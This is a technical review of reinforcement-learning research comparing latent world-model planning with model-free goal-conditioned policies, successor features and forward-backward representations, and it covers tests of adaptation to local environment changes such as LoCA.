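Each prediction builds on the previous one, so training penalizes compounding error over the 16 steps of a rollout. Extra loss terms prevent representation collapse. To reach a goal g, PLDM searches for the action sequence with the lowest

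cost = Σₜ ‖h(g) − ẑₜ‖

where the sum runs over the predicted steps, and it replans every few steps or more often. PLDM has no policy or value function, so a new task requires only a new cost.

### Two rooms and a door

In the Two-Rooms environment, the agent is a dot in a 64×64-pixel image of two rooms joined by a door. It has 200 steps to reach a goal in the other room. The standard dataset has 3 million transitions from trajectories that each keep roughly to one direction, and about 35% of these trajectories pass through the door. Another dataset of the same size has no trajectories that pass through the door.

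| Method | Success with good data | Success with no trajectories through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM | 79.6% | 34.4% |

The planner, PLDM, came last when the data were good. These data contain thousands of journeys between the rooms, so a policy only has to generalize from those journeys to similar ones. Sobal and colleagues suggest that PLDM benefits less from good trajectories because it learns dynamics instead of behaviour.

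The planning objective may also have limited PLDM's performance, since a small latent distance to the goal doesn't guarantee a short route. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a similar two-room task with distant goals. LeWorldModel's latent state encoded the agent's position almost perfectly, but position accounted for less than 1% of the squared distance that the planner minimized. Planning succeeded in 7.0% of trials, compared with 84.7% for a GCIQL policy. Replacing the distance with a learned estimate of the number of steps between two states, while leaving the world model unchanged, raised LeWorldModel's success rate to 96.7% and PLDM's from 32.7% to 84.0%.

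This learned cost resembles a value function and depends on the data in a similar way. In one training run, a cost trained on pairs of states at most 50 steps apart reached 35.0%, compared with 97.5% for one trained on pairs from whole trajectories.

When the training data had no trajectories through the doorway, the four goal-conditioned methods did badly because they had never trained on a goal in the other room. PLDM also struggled because it had to predict steps through the doorway that were missing from the data. Its lead over HIQL is smaller than HIQL's variation across training runs. HILP still succeeded every time, which Sobal and colleagues attribute to the structure of its latent space. Presumably the two sides of the doorway look so similar that HILP places them next to each other in that space, and a policy that can move in any latent direction continues through the doorway. An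 agent can therefore combine separate pieces of experience without a model that predicts the next state.

Shortening the trajectories had a similar effect. Crossing from one bottom corner to the other takes about 90 steps, so a dataset of 16-step trajectories contains no complete example of the hardest journeys. The goal-conditioned methods failed on this dataset, while HILP and PLDM performed much better. Both were also the most robust when the recorded agent moved at random and rarely got far from its starting point. Random steps are as informative about dynamics as skilled ones, but random trajectories provide only nearby goals for training a policy.

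PLDM had its clearest advantage in this environment when data were scarce. It succeeded in almost half of the trials after training on a few thousand transitions, whereas HILP needed more data than the other model-free methods. The agent moves by the same rule almost everywhere in the two rooms, so a few examples cover most of what PLDM has to learn. HILP instead has to learn the distances between states, including those in different rooms.

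### A chaser and unseen mazes

Sobal and colleagues next gave the agents trained on good data a task that reverses the original one. A second agent chases the first along the shortest path, and the first must stay at least 1.4 pixels away for 100 steps. The goal-conditioned policies can't do this, because they accept only a state to reach. PLDM maximizes its distance from the chaser instead of minimizing its distance to a goal, and HILP reverses its direction of movement. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept a greater distance, probably because moving directly away from a chaser can lead into a corner, which a planner can foresee. The experimenters supplied the new objective, so the test shows that the learned dynamics were reusable but not that the agent could discover a new reward.

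Planning had its largest advantage in unseen mazes. Each maze is a 4×4 grid with random walls. The agent sees it from above and has momentum. The training data consist of a million transitions of random movement in 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes. When Sobal and colleagues trained and tested the methods in a single maze, all six succeeded at least 97% of the time. In new mazes, PLDM did well after training on only five layouts, while the model-free methods mostly failed and did worse as the test mazes differed more from the training mazes.

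A policy for unseen mazes has to infer which way to go from the whole picture of the maze, and five mazes provide few examples of how walls determine a route. The dynamics depend only on the agent's velocity, its action and any nearby wall, and five mazes provide thousands of examples of these interactions. The planner then finds the route by search. This result supports Young and colleagues' prediction that a model would help in unseen mazes if the agent planned with it at test time.

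The methods had the same data but differed in other ways. PLDM used the same image encoder as the model-free methods in Two-Rooms, but in the mazes it used small convolutional networks that preserve the spatial layout of the image and apply the same local rule at every position. That design suits maze dynamics very well and may explain part of PLDM's lead. Sobal and colleagues also tuned PLDM's learning rate and five loss weights for individual datasets, but in Two-Rooms they left most settings of the model-free methods at their defaults.

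Planning was also slow. PLDM took 13.44 seconds per episode in Two-Rooms, about 100 times as long as GCIQL, which took 0.12 seconds. Every task in the study involved steering a point through a simple, deterministic environment, and Sobal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings carry over to physical robots.

### Larger mazes and a pushing task

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), which shares a lead author with the PLDM study, repeats part of the comparison on harder tasks. The first uses larger mazes of 10×10 cells, with 25 for training and 20 for testing. The second is Push-T, a block-pushing task, where the planner uses DINO-WM, a world model built on a pretrained image encoder.

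The study also tests a hierarchical planner. A second world model predicts the outcome of whole stretches of movement, and the first state in the resulting plan becomes the subgoal for an ordinary planner.

| Method | Push-T, goal 25 steps away | Push-T, goal 75 steps away | New mazes, 5–8 cells | New mazes, 13–16 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIQL | 40% | 7.5% | 85% | 33% |
| HIQL | 55% | 20% | 88% | 48% |
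| HILP | 25% | 0% | 48% | 10% |
| Ordinary planner | 84% | 17% | 100% | 44% |
| Hierarchical planner | 89% | 61% | 100% | 83% |

The ordinary planner did best on nearby goals in both tasks, but GCIQL and HIQL no longer failed in new mazes. They may have benefited from training on 25 layouts, although the mazes and data also differ from those in the first study. For the most distant goals, HIQL did slightly better than the ordinary planner in both tasks. Long rollouts accumulate errors, and minimizing the distance to the goal can trap a planner behind a wall when the route first leads away from the goal. The hierarchical planner reduces both problems.

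HILP reached every goal in Two-Rooms when it had plenty of good data, but it was the worst method here. The number of steps between two places in a maze depends on all the walls between them, so the distances HILP learned in other mazes may be wrong in a new one.

### Manipulation tasks in OGBench

OGBench is a benchmark for learning to reach goals from fixed datasets, with tasks that include mazes and robot-arm manipulation. In *VPFlow*, Hu and Xu (2026) tested PLDM, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2 on 13 of OGBench's image datasets. All three planners scored zero on 12 of them, while CRL averaged 27.5% across all 13.

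Hu and Xu's settings may have hurt PLDM. They dropped the loss term that trains a network to infer the action from two successive latent states. They also replanned every 25 steps, whereas Sobal and colleagues replanned every one to four. But TD-MPC2 did no better, even though it replanned every five steps and trained on rewards computed from the simulator's true state.

The choice of datasets also matters. Hu and Xu used OGBench's "navigate" and "play" datasets but not its "stitch" datasets, which are made of short segments that an agent must combine. According to *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026), noisy expert policies that cross the whole environment generated the navigate data, and scripted manipulation generated the play data. Hu and Xu's maze data therefore resemble the good data on which PLDM lost in Two-Rooms.

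Hu and Xu's own planner, VPFlow, did much better. Its world model learns only to predict values. If a recorded trajectory reaches a goal d steps after some state, and every step before the goal costs 1, the return from that state is

−(1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ)

The model learns to predict this number after each of a series of actions, and its latent states need not match the encodings of real observations. This makes it a value-equivalent model for reaching goals. VPFlow also learns a policy that turns random noise into actions like those in the data. The planner searches over this noise, which keeps its plans close to recorded behaviour.

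On 17 datasets that give the agent the physical state directly, VPFlow averaged 63.2%, compared with 32.9% for GCIQL, the best model-free baseline. On the 13 image datasets, VPFlow averaged 37.6% and CRL averaged 27.5%, although CRL did better in the image-based ant mazes.

Most of VPFlow's lead came from its search. Its policy alone averaged 28.0% over all 30 datasets, close to CRL's 26%. Searching over noise raised this to 52.1%, but searching directly over actions lowered it to 10.0%. Hu and Xu attribute the drop to model exploitation through actions unlike those in the data. Training the model to predict latent states instead of values also lowered success, from 78.4% to 28.0% on one manipulation dataset with direct access to the physical state.

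These margins probably overstate VPFlow's advantage. Hu and Xu chose its planning settings for each dataset by success rate and did not compare it with hierarchical methods such as HIQL. Newer goal-conditioned methods may also be stronger than the baselines they used. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares 13 methods on a large OGBench point maze, where implicit Q-learning averages 34% and the best method averages 71%.

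### A policy and a planner with the same encoder

In *INTACT*, Sun, Geng and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison by training a world model and a goal-conditioned policy together, with a shared encoder. They used the four tasks on which Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel, including Push-T and moving a cube with a robot arm. Searching for plans in the world model succeeded in 80.9% of trials on average and took 1.65 seconds per plan. The policy succeeded in 95.6% without search and took under 5 milliseconds per plan. A small search around the policy's plan raised success to 96.6%.

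The policy normally used the world model to predict where its first few actions would lead before choosing the next ones. On Push-T, it did slightly better without these predictions, when it observed the real environment after each short block of actions. Its training data contained only successful expert trajectories, so this is another case of a policy beating a planner when the data are good. The policy also shared an encoder trained to predict dynamics, so the result doesn't show that learning a world model was useless.

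Absolute scores on these four tasks depend heavily on how researchers choose the starting states and goals. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) notes that 38% of the sampled cube trials already meet the success criterion at the start. In *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026), LeWorldModel's success rate with the cube rises from 32.0% to 71.9% when the trials follow the original sampling rule. Trials that any method would pass make the difference between a planner and a policy look smaller than it is.

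## Zero-shot tests on new rewards: successor features and task-agnostic models

PLDM and HILP both attempted the chaser task without further training, but only PLDM used planning. The task is one case of a more general problem. An agent learns about an environment, with no reward or with rewards for other tasks, and must then do well on a new reward function without collecting more experience.

With a world model, an agent does most of the work of choosing how to act after the reward is known, by searching in the model or training a policy in it. Other methods do this work beforehand by learning predictions from which the agent can directly compute values for a new reward. "Zero-shot" can refer to either approach. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) reserves the term for agents that need no further planning or learning. *Planning to Explore via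 Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) also applies it to policies trained inside a world model after the reward is known, provided the agent doesn't interact with the environment again. Two zero-shot scores may therefore reflect very different amounts of computation.

### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of features:

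r(s,a,s′) = φ(s,a,s′)·w

The vector φ describes what happened in a transition, and w gives the worth of each feature. Only w differs between tasks. Writing φ₁, φ₂ and so on for the features of successive transitions, the value of taking action a in state s and then following a policy π is

Q(s,a) = E( φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + … ) = E( φ₁ + γφ₂ + … )·w = ψ(s,a)·w

The vector ψ(s,a) contains the successor features, the expected discounted total of each feature under π. Each total satisfies a Bellman equation with a feature in place of the reward, so the agent can learn it with ordinary value-learning methods. For a new w, the dot product of ψ(s,a) and w gives the value of the old policy on the new task.

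Barreto and colleagues introduced generalized policy improvement, which uses evaluations of old policies to choose actions. The agent keeps the successor features of several policies. In each state s, it computes ψᵢ(s,a)·w for every action a and every stored policy i, and takes the action with the highest result. If the successor features are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well as each stored policy from every state, and it can do better than all of them.

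Suppose the corridor of five cells has a charger at each end, and reaching either one ends the episode. The two features are "arrived in cell 1" and "arrived in cell 5". The agent has stored "always left" and "always right", which it learned when only one charger paid, and γ is 0.9. In cell 2 it compares these options:

| First step | Policy afterwards | ψ | Value if both chargers pay 1 | Value if the left one pays 0.5 |
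|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Either (the episode is over) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right | Always right | (0, 0.81) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Right | Always left | (0.81, 0) | 0.81 | 0.41 |

If both chargers give a reward of 1, the agent steps left in cell 2 and, by symmetry, right in cell 4, so it goes to the nearer charger. This is optimal, and neither stored policy does it from every cell. If the left charger gives a reward of only 0.5, the agent correctly takes the longer route to the right charger.

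Now suppose the agent has stored only "always right", and the new reward is 1 for cell 1 and nothing for cell 5. In cell 2 the agent still steps left, because that step earns the reward directly. But in cells 3 and 4 every option has a value of 0, because after any first step the stored policy takes the agent right to cell 5, so the agent has no reason to prefer left. A planner with a correct model of movement would find the charger by searching two or three steps ahead.

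The second theorem of Barreto and colleagues bounds the loss relative to the best policy for the new task:

loss ≤ 2 ( φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε ) / (1 − γ)

Here φ_max is the largest length of a feature vector, wⱼ are the weights of the tasks for which the agent has stored optimal policies, and ε is the largest error in its value estimates. The agent should do well if it has solved a similar task before. However, the bound is too loose to be informative in the corridor. In the successful example with two equal chargers, the nearest stored task is at distance 1 and the bound is 20, although no return exceeds 1 and the actual loss is 0. In the failed example, the bound is about 28. The bound guarantees a loss below 0.1 only if the new weights lie within 0.005 of a stored task's weights.

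In the first experiment, an agent collected objects in four rooms while the rewards for three object types changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. The agent kept learning during each task, so this was not a zero-shot test. An experiment with a simulated robot arm came closer. The arm trained on four target positions and also improved on eight others. But the features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the experimenters had built the test tasks into them.

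The method's weak point is its features. The two features above can't represent a reward for stopping in cell 3. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) proves that some guarantee still holds for rewards outside the span of the features, but the agent still can't use features that ignore cell 3 to predict how often it will be there.

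### Between model-free and model-based

Successor features generalize the successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993 and which has one feature for every state. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a matrix Ψ whose entry (i, j) is the expected discounted number of visits to state j from state i. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, then

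Ψ = I + γPΨ

The agent learns Ψ the way a model-free agent learns values, by comparing successive estimates, without simulating trajectories. But Ψ still contains the dynamics, since rearranging the equation gives P = (I − Ψ⁻¹)/γ. One can recover the transition probabilities of every action from a version of Ψ that also specifies the first action.

With fewer features than states, that recovery generally fails. In the corridor, the pair (0, 0.81) encodes that the robot will reach cell 5 on its third step, but not which cells it passes through. The totals also hold for only one policy. A world model predicts what follows from an action, and an agent can chain these predictions into behaviour it has never tried. Successor features predict what the agent will encounter in the long run if it takes an action and then follows its old policy, which was not what the robot in cell 4 needed to know.

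Successor features require no model rollout, so errors can't compound along one. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization*, describe a choice between the compounding errors of model rollouts and the difficulty of finding a good policy with successor features. Their method learns the distribution of feature totals that occur in a dataset, along with a policy for achieving a chosen total.

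### Forward-backward representations

Choosing among a few stored policies fails when none suits the new reward. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) instead learn a continuous family of policies and a rule that picks the right one for any reward.

Let M(s,a,s′,a′) be the expected discounted number of visits to the pair (s′,a′), starting with action a in state s and then following a policy. The value of that policy for any reward r is then

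Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s′,a′) r(s′,a′)

where the sum runs over all pairs (s′,a′). This holds for every reward but only for one policy. Touati and Ollivier label each policy with a task vector z of d numbers and train two networks, a forward one F and a backward one B, whose outputs also have d numbers. The networks should satisfy two conditions for every z:

M_z(s,a,s′,a′) = F(s,a,z)·B(s′,a′)

π_z(s) = the action a with the highest F(s,a,z)·z

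When a reward r arrives, the agent computes z = Σ r(s′,a′)B(s′,a′). Substituting the first condition into the formula for Q gives

Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)·Σ B(s′,a′)r(s′,a′) = F(s,a,z)·z

The second condition ensures that π_z always takes the action that maximizes this quantity. The policy is therefore greedy with respect to its own value function, which makes it optimal.

Large environments have too many state-action pairs to sum over, so the agent averages r·B over the pairs in its training data, and the first condition gains a matching factor for how common each pair is in that data. If the task is to reach a known state, z is the output of B for that state. To make the agent avoid certain places on the way, the user subtracts a multiple of B's output for each place from z. None of these steps requires planning or further training.

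Training uses recorded transitions without rewards. Visits from one state equal the present visit plus γ times the visits from the next state, so the networks can learn by reducing the mismatch between their predictions for successive states. Values of z are drawn at random during training, which in effect trains the networks on random rewards. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore calls the method only "pseudo reward-free".

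### How many rewards fit into one vector

The derivation assumed that the product F·B can equal M exactly. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that this requires d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. So d must be at least ten for the corridor with five cells and two actions, and infinite for a robot with continuous joint angles. With a smaller d, some rewards always make the error in the predicted optimal values arbitrarily large.

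A formula in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) shows what happens to such rewards. Each z corresponds to the reward

R_z(s) = B(s)·E(BBᵀ)⁻¹z

which is linear in B. If z comes from averaging r·B, then R_z is the least-squares approximation of r by the outputs of B. The agent optimizes that approximation and ignores the remainder. So the linear rewards of successor features return, except that the agent has learned the features itself.

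Touati and Ollivier expected the representation to favour rewards that vary smoothly over space and to blur local detail. In a maze with d = 25, their agent often stopped right next to its goal, while a heatmap for d = 75 was much sharper. About 100 dimensions were enough to navigate in the Atari game Ms. Pacman from pixels. Touati and Ollivier also proved that the loss is at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward, where ε is the average error of the representation. This bound has one factor of 1/(1 − γ) where the simulation lemma has two, but the comparison makes the method look better than it is, because ε measures error in long-run visits, which already accumulates over the horizon, rather than error in a single step.

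Zheng and colleagues also question whether training converges, because F and the policies depend on each other. In an environment with three states and three actions, the networks had not reached the exact solution after 100,000 updates, though the remaining errors were small. Their simpler variant, one-step FB, converged within 40,000 updates. It learns F and B only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once for each new reward.

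Benchmark evidence has shifted since 2022. That year, Touati and colleagues found that forward-backward representations were the best and most consistent method on simulated robots. Given a good replay buffer, they reached 85% of the performance of agents trained on the reward. The performance of successor features depended heavily on the choice of φ. Features derived from the Laplacian, which reflects how easily states lead to one another, did well, while those from autoencoders or transition models were unreliable. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues reimplemented seven methods because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results. Some of their average scores follow. The first three rows show returns on the ExORL datasets, and the rest show scores on OGBench.

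| Domain | Laplacian | ICVF | HILP | TD-JEPA | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 228 | 619 | 393 | 316 | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 125 | 187 | 116 | 185 | 271 | 378 |
| Quadruped | 462 | 546 | 352 | 461 | 246 | 645 |
| Large ant maze | 9 | 23 | 34 | 14 | 25 | 30 |
| Single cube | 6 | 13 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Single cube, from images | – | – | 8 | 13 | 12 | 14 |

No method does best on every task. ICVF and HILP, which learn distances to goals, do best on some of the goal-reaching tasks, where the reward is nonzero only at the goal. FB came last of the seven methods on the quadruped. *TD-JEPA* (2025) introduces a method that learns to predict its own latent states over many steps for a whole family of policies, and reports that it matches or beats the best methods on 13 datasets, especially when learning from pixels. The reimplementation only partly supports this. Every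 method also rarely succeeds with a single cube, so the claim that these methods can optimize any reward is more accurate for their mathematics than for current agents.

### Behaviour models for humanoids

A humanoid robot that explores at random mostly learns how to fall. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, report that when data cover the environment poorly, forward-backward training tends to collapse to a few policies that perform badly on the tasks of interest. They address this with recordings of human movement, which contain no actions or rewards. They convert each recording into a task vector by averaging B over its states. They also train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the recorded states from the states visited by the policy with the same task vector. The policy gets a bonus for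 visiting states that are hard to distinguish from the recorded ones.

The result, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated human body with 23 actuated parts. It accepts a reward function, a pose or a motion to imitate, and converts each into a vector z. Tirinzoni and colleagues found it competitive with agents trained for the individual tasks and better than model-based baselines and other unsupervised methods. The recordings gave it an advantage separate from the choice between successor measures and world models. They narrow the possible movements to those worth learning, so the agent is presumably weaker on rewards that call for movements people don't make.

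*BFM-Zero* (2025) applied the approach to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The robot tracks motions, reaches poses and responds to reward functions without further training. To help the policy transfer from simulation to the robot, *BFM-Zero* added shaped rewards, randomized the simulator and gave the policy a history of observations. The robot's behaviour therefore depends only partly on the rewards users specify.

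### World models explored without a task

A world model isn't limited by the size of a task vector, but it still needs data from the parts of the environment that a future reward might make important. Plan2Explore (Sekar et al.) collects such data by looking for situations that its model can't yet predict. It trains five small networks alongside a Dreamer world model to predict the features of the next image. The networks' predictions differ where they have little data, and the variance among them serves as the exploration reward. Noise that more data can't remove doesn't attract the agent for long, because all five networks converge on the same average prediction.

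The exploring policy trains on imagined rollouts, so it can steer toward predicted disagreement several steps ahead. A version that looked only one step beyond recorded states had a zero-shot return of 9 on a simulated cheetah running task, compared with 784 for the full method.

When given a reward function, the agent uses it to label its stored experience, trains a reward head on the labels, and trains a new actor and critic in imagination. Sekar and colleagues tested this in 2020 on 20 simulated robot tasks with image inputs, after 3.5 million steps of exploration. The average return was 564, compared with 342 after random exploration and 695 for a Dreamer agent that had received the task's reward throughout. The 564 is 81% of the rewarded agent's return, but this is not directly comparable to the 85% for forward-backward representations because the tasks, data and reference agents differ.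 Results also varied widely between tasks. Plan2Explore beat the rewarded agent at making a one-legged robot hop (433 against 337) but reached only 183 against 921 at making a quadruped walk.

Another of their experiments shows that the data used to train the world model also matters. They used the data that Dreamer had collected while learning to make the cheetah run forward to train policies for running backward and flipping. These policies did about as well as ones based on random exploration, even for running backward, whereas Plan2Explore did well on all of these tasks. Forward-backward methods face the same problem, and *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) uses a similar solution. It trains several versions of F and explores where they disagree, which reduced the amount of data needed.

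*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) trains robot policies in a world model that has not seen the target tasks. The reward comes from a vision-language model, which judges from the imagined images whether the robot succeeded. The policies reached 52.3% on unseen simulated tasks, compared with 47.9% for policies trained in the real simulator with true rewards and about 500 trials. Both began from a policy fine-tuned on one demonstration, so the policy needed data from the target tasks even though the world model did not. More accurate world models consistently led to better policies.

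### Rewards defined on symbolic variables

Labelling old experience and training a new reward head is an indirect way to use a reward function that is already written down. The function may be a simple formula such as "the robot is in cell 3", but it can't be applied directly to a latent state, which has no entry for the cell number. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) extends DreamerV3 with a network that predicts a few named variables from the latent state, and computes the reward from those variables alone. If the model gives a 90% probability that the robot is in the goal's column and 80% that it is in the goal's row, the expected reward for being at the goal is 0.72. Moving the goal requires changing only its column and row numbers in the formula.

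The variables only need to determine the reward. In a grid world, they included the robot's coordinates but not its orientation, which the latent state still has to track for control. In Sokoban, they were the positions of the boxes.

Tamassia and colleagues trained models on one task in each of five environments, then moved the goal to the opposite side. Planning by tree search succeeded in 75.6% of trials when the variables in every training state were labeled, and in 69.6% when only a few states were labeled. The same search in a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3%, so model error explains only a small part of the failures. Most occurred because the search was limited to 256 expansions per move and had no value function to guide it, so it rarely found distant goals.

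Training a new policy in imagination avoided that limit, and the fully labelled model adapted almost immediately in all five environments. DreamerV3, with a new reward head trained on relabelled experience, failed to adapt in all five, and letting its whole world model change helped in only one. The comparison is somewhat unfair because DreamerV3 had no labels and, in two environments, had not reliably learned even the original task. The new model's version without labels, which is a closer match, adapted in four of the five.

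Writing a new reward as a formula over learned variables requires someone to choose those variables in advance and usually label them. If the network learns a variable wrongly, the formula rewards the wrong states, and no formula can express a reward that depends on anything outside the chosen variables. In text environments, *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) reduces this burden by turning descriptions into structured states and computing the reward from how well they match the goal. In its tests, the error of reward models trained on labelled examples rose by 138% in new domains, so a learned reward head can be the part that fails to generalize.

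### Stored behaviour or planning

The methods differ in what they require before the reward arrives and in how much work they leave until afterwards.

| Method | Required beforehand | Work for a new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Successor features with stored policies | Features that make the reward linear; a policy for a similar task | Find w, then compare the stored policies at each step |
| Forward-backward representation | Broad data; enough dimensions for the reward's detail | Average r·B over the data |
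| World model with imagination training | Broad data | Train a policy, and a reward head unless there is a formula |
| World model with planning | Broad data; predictions that stay accurate over the plan | Search before every few actions |

Adapting to a new reward by computing a single average is a large practical advantage for a robot that gets a new instruction every minute. The advantage is smaller if the reward depends on fine detail or on combinations of behaviour that training never covered, because the agent can't search for a better answer.

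Few experiments have compared the two families directly. The comparison by Zheng and colleagues includes no planner with a world model. The most informative test comes from a method that combines the two. In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) start with a set of trained policies and learn a model that predicts the state a policy will reach after a random number of steps, whose average the planner can choose. Unlike F·B, this model generates future states, so the agent can apply any reward function to them without compressing that function into a vector. A plan is a sequence of policies, and the agent estimates its value by sampling one future state per policy and taking a weighted sum of their rewards. Errors have fewer chances to compound because a few long jumps replace hundreds of single steps.

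On long OGBench tasks, planning over policies did three times as well on average as planning over single actions with a one-step world model. It also consistently did better than using the policies without planning. Part of the gain over single-action planning probably comes from searching among sensible behaviours instead of arbitrary actions, as in VPFlow. The gain over the policies alone suggests that planning helps even when the agent already has policies for many goals.

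*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) combines the families in the opposite order. It first learns features by predicting future latent states, as a world model does, with an extra term to keep the features diverse. It then learns successor measures using these features. The prediction depends on the recorded actions and not on any policy, so the features avoid the circular training that Zheng and colleagues criticize. The agent still doesn't need to plan when given a reward.

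## Tests in which the environment changes after training

In most of the tests on new rewards, experimenters gave the agent the new reward function or examples of it. In practice, a change can also happen without notice, and the agent may encounter it in only one place. Suppose a robot knows a long corridor with a charger at each end and discovers, while at the right end, that the charger there has become weak. If the robot has a world model, it should need to relearn only that fact and recompute its behaviour, so it should go left the next time it starts in the middle. A robot with only stored values or a policy would have to go right again, perhaps many times, before its behaviour changed.

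### The Local Change Adaptation test

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned this claim into a test called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). They modelled it on experiments that neuroscientists use to distinguish planning from habit in humans and animals. The environment has two places that end an episode, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Around T1 lies a small zone that an agent can enter but not leave.

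| Phase | Where training episodes start | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anywhere | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | Only in the zone around T1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Anywhere | 1 | 2 |

In phase 1, the agent learns to go to T1 from almost everywhere. With γ = 0.97, a reward of 4 is worth more than a reward of 2 unless it is at least 23 steps farther away. In phase 2, the reward at T1 drops without any signal to the agent, and T2 becomes the better destination from most of the environment. But the agent can't leave the zone, so it experiences only the new reward, again and again. The test needs this confinement because an agent that could roam freely would eventually discover by trial and error that T2 is better, with or without a model.

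van Seijen and colleagues measured adaptation in phase 3. They paused training at regular intervals, started the agent about midway between T1 and T2, and recorded the fraction f of episodes in which it reached T2 in time. The LoCA regret is

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) · (training steps between evaluations)

It is 0 for an agent that heads for T2 from the very first evaluation.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test. They pointed out that the speed of relearning in phase 3 also depends on exploration and on how the agent represents its observations. In their test, an agent counts as adaptive if its return is close to the best possible in both phase 1 and phase 2, usually measured in evaluation episodes that start from points throughout the environment. The test is inconclusive for an agent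 that never masters phase 1.

Tabular agents in a small grid world behaved largely as the theory predicts. Van Seijen and colleagues found that an agent with a one-step model and thorough planning had a regret of 0, even when they slowed its learning tenfold or added irrelevant inputs. The model-free methods Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning had regrets of about 15,000 and 40,000 steps.

Some agents with models did no better. One had a model that predicted two steps ahead from a single action, and its regret was about 25,000. The agent's position after two steps also depends on its second action, so the model's predictions reflected the agent's old habit of walking to T1. Wan and colleagues found the same failure in their version, and also in an agent that had a sound one-step model but updated only the value of its current state. In phase 2 both model-based agents mostly moved back and forth and collected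 nothing, while Sarsa(λ) kept walking to T1 and collecting a reward of 1.

### How MuZero, PlaNet and Dreamer did

In 2020, van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on Mountain Car, where a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill. T1 was at the top of the hill, and the car reached T2 by being almost stationary at the bottom. MuZero's best regret was 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). Without the first two phases, the same version of MuZero learned the task more slowly than Sarsa(λ), so its advantage came from something it had carried over from those phases. But it still had to relearn part of its behaviour by experience, even though the task is far simpler than the Atari games it had mastered.

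Wan and colleagues trace part of this failure to MuZero's value targets, which come partly from the stored results of earlier searches. In phase 2 the agent never returns to states outside the zone, so the stored targets for those states still reflect a reward of 4 at T1. The values outside the zone therefore don't change, even if the model has learned the new reward.

PlaNet, a predecessor of Dreamer, searches for actions in its model at every step and has no value function that could go out of date in this way. PlaNet couldn't solve Mountain Car, so Wan and colleagues tested it and DreamerV2 on a simulated two-jointed arm seen from above, with a target in each of two opposite corners. Both agents learned phase 1 and failed phase 2.

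The cause was the models' training data. When Wan and colleagues did not empty the replay buffer, it still contained many transitions with the old reward, so the model overestimated the reward at T1. Both agents then did badly even in phase 3, when they could move freely again. When Wan and colleagues emptied the buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with random episodes, the model learned the correct reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Neural networks tend to lose what they learned about inputs that no longer appear in training, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

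Wan and colleagues avoided both problems with a simpler agent, a modified linear Dyna agent whose features each cover a small region, so that learning about one state hardly affects predictions for distant ones. It came close to the best possible return in phase 2 of Mountain Car, where Sarsa(λ) failed. A version with neural networks did not adapt well. The broad generalization that makes neural networks useful in new situations also made it hard to change one learned fact without changing others.

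### Forgetting old data locally

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, changed which data the agent discards. Their replay buffer, LoFo, deletes the oldest transition near the one being added, whereas an ordinary buffer, once full, deletes the oldest transition overall.

The agent first learns which states are near each other by exploring at random and training a network to place states close together if they are one action apart. When a new transition arrives, the agent finds all stored transitions that began within a set distance of it. If there are already too many, it deletes the oldest. In phase 2 of LoCA, new transitions therefore replace those with the old rewards at T1, while transitions from the rest of the environment stay in the buffer.

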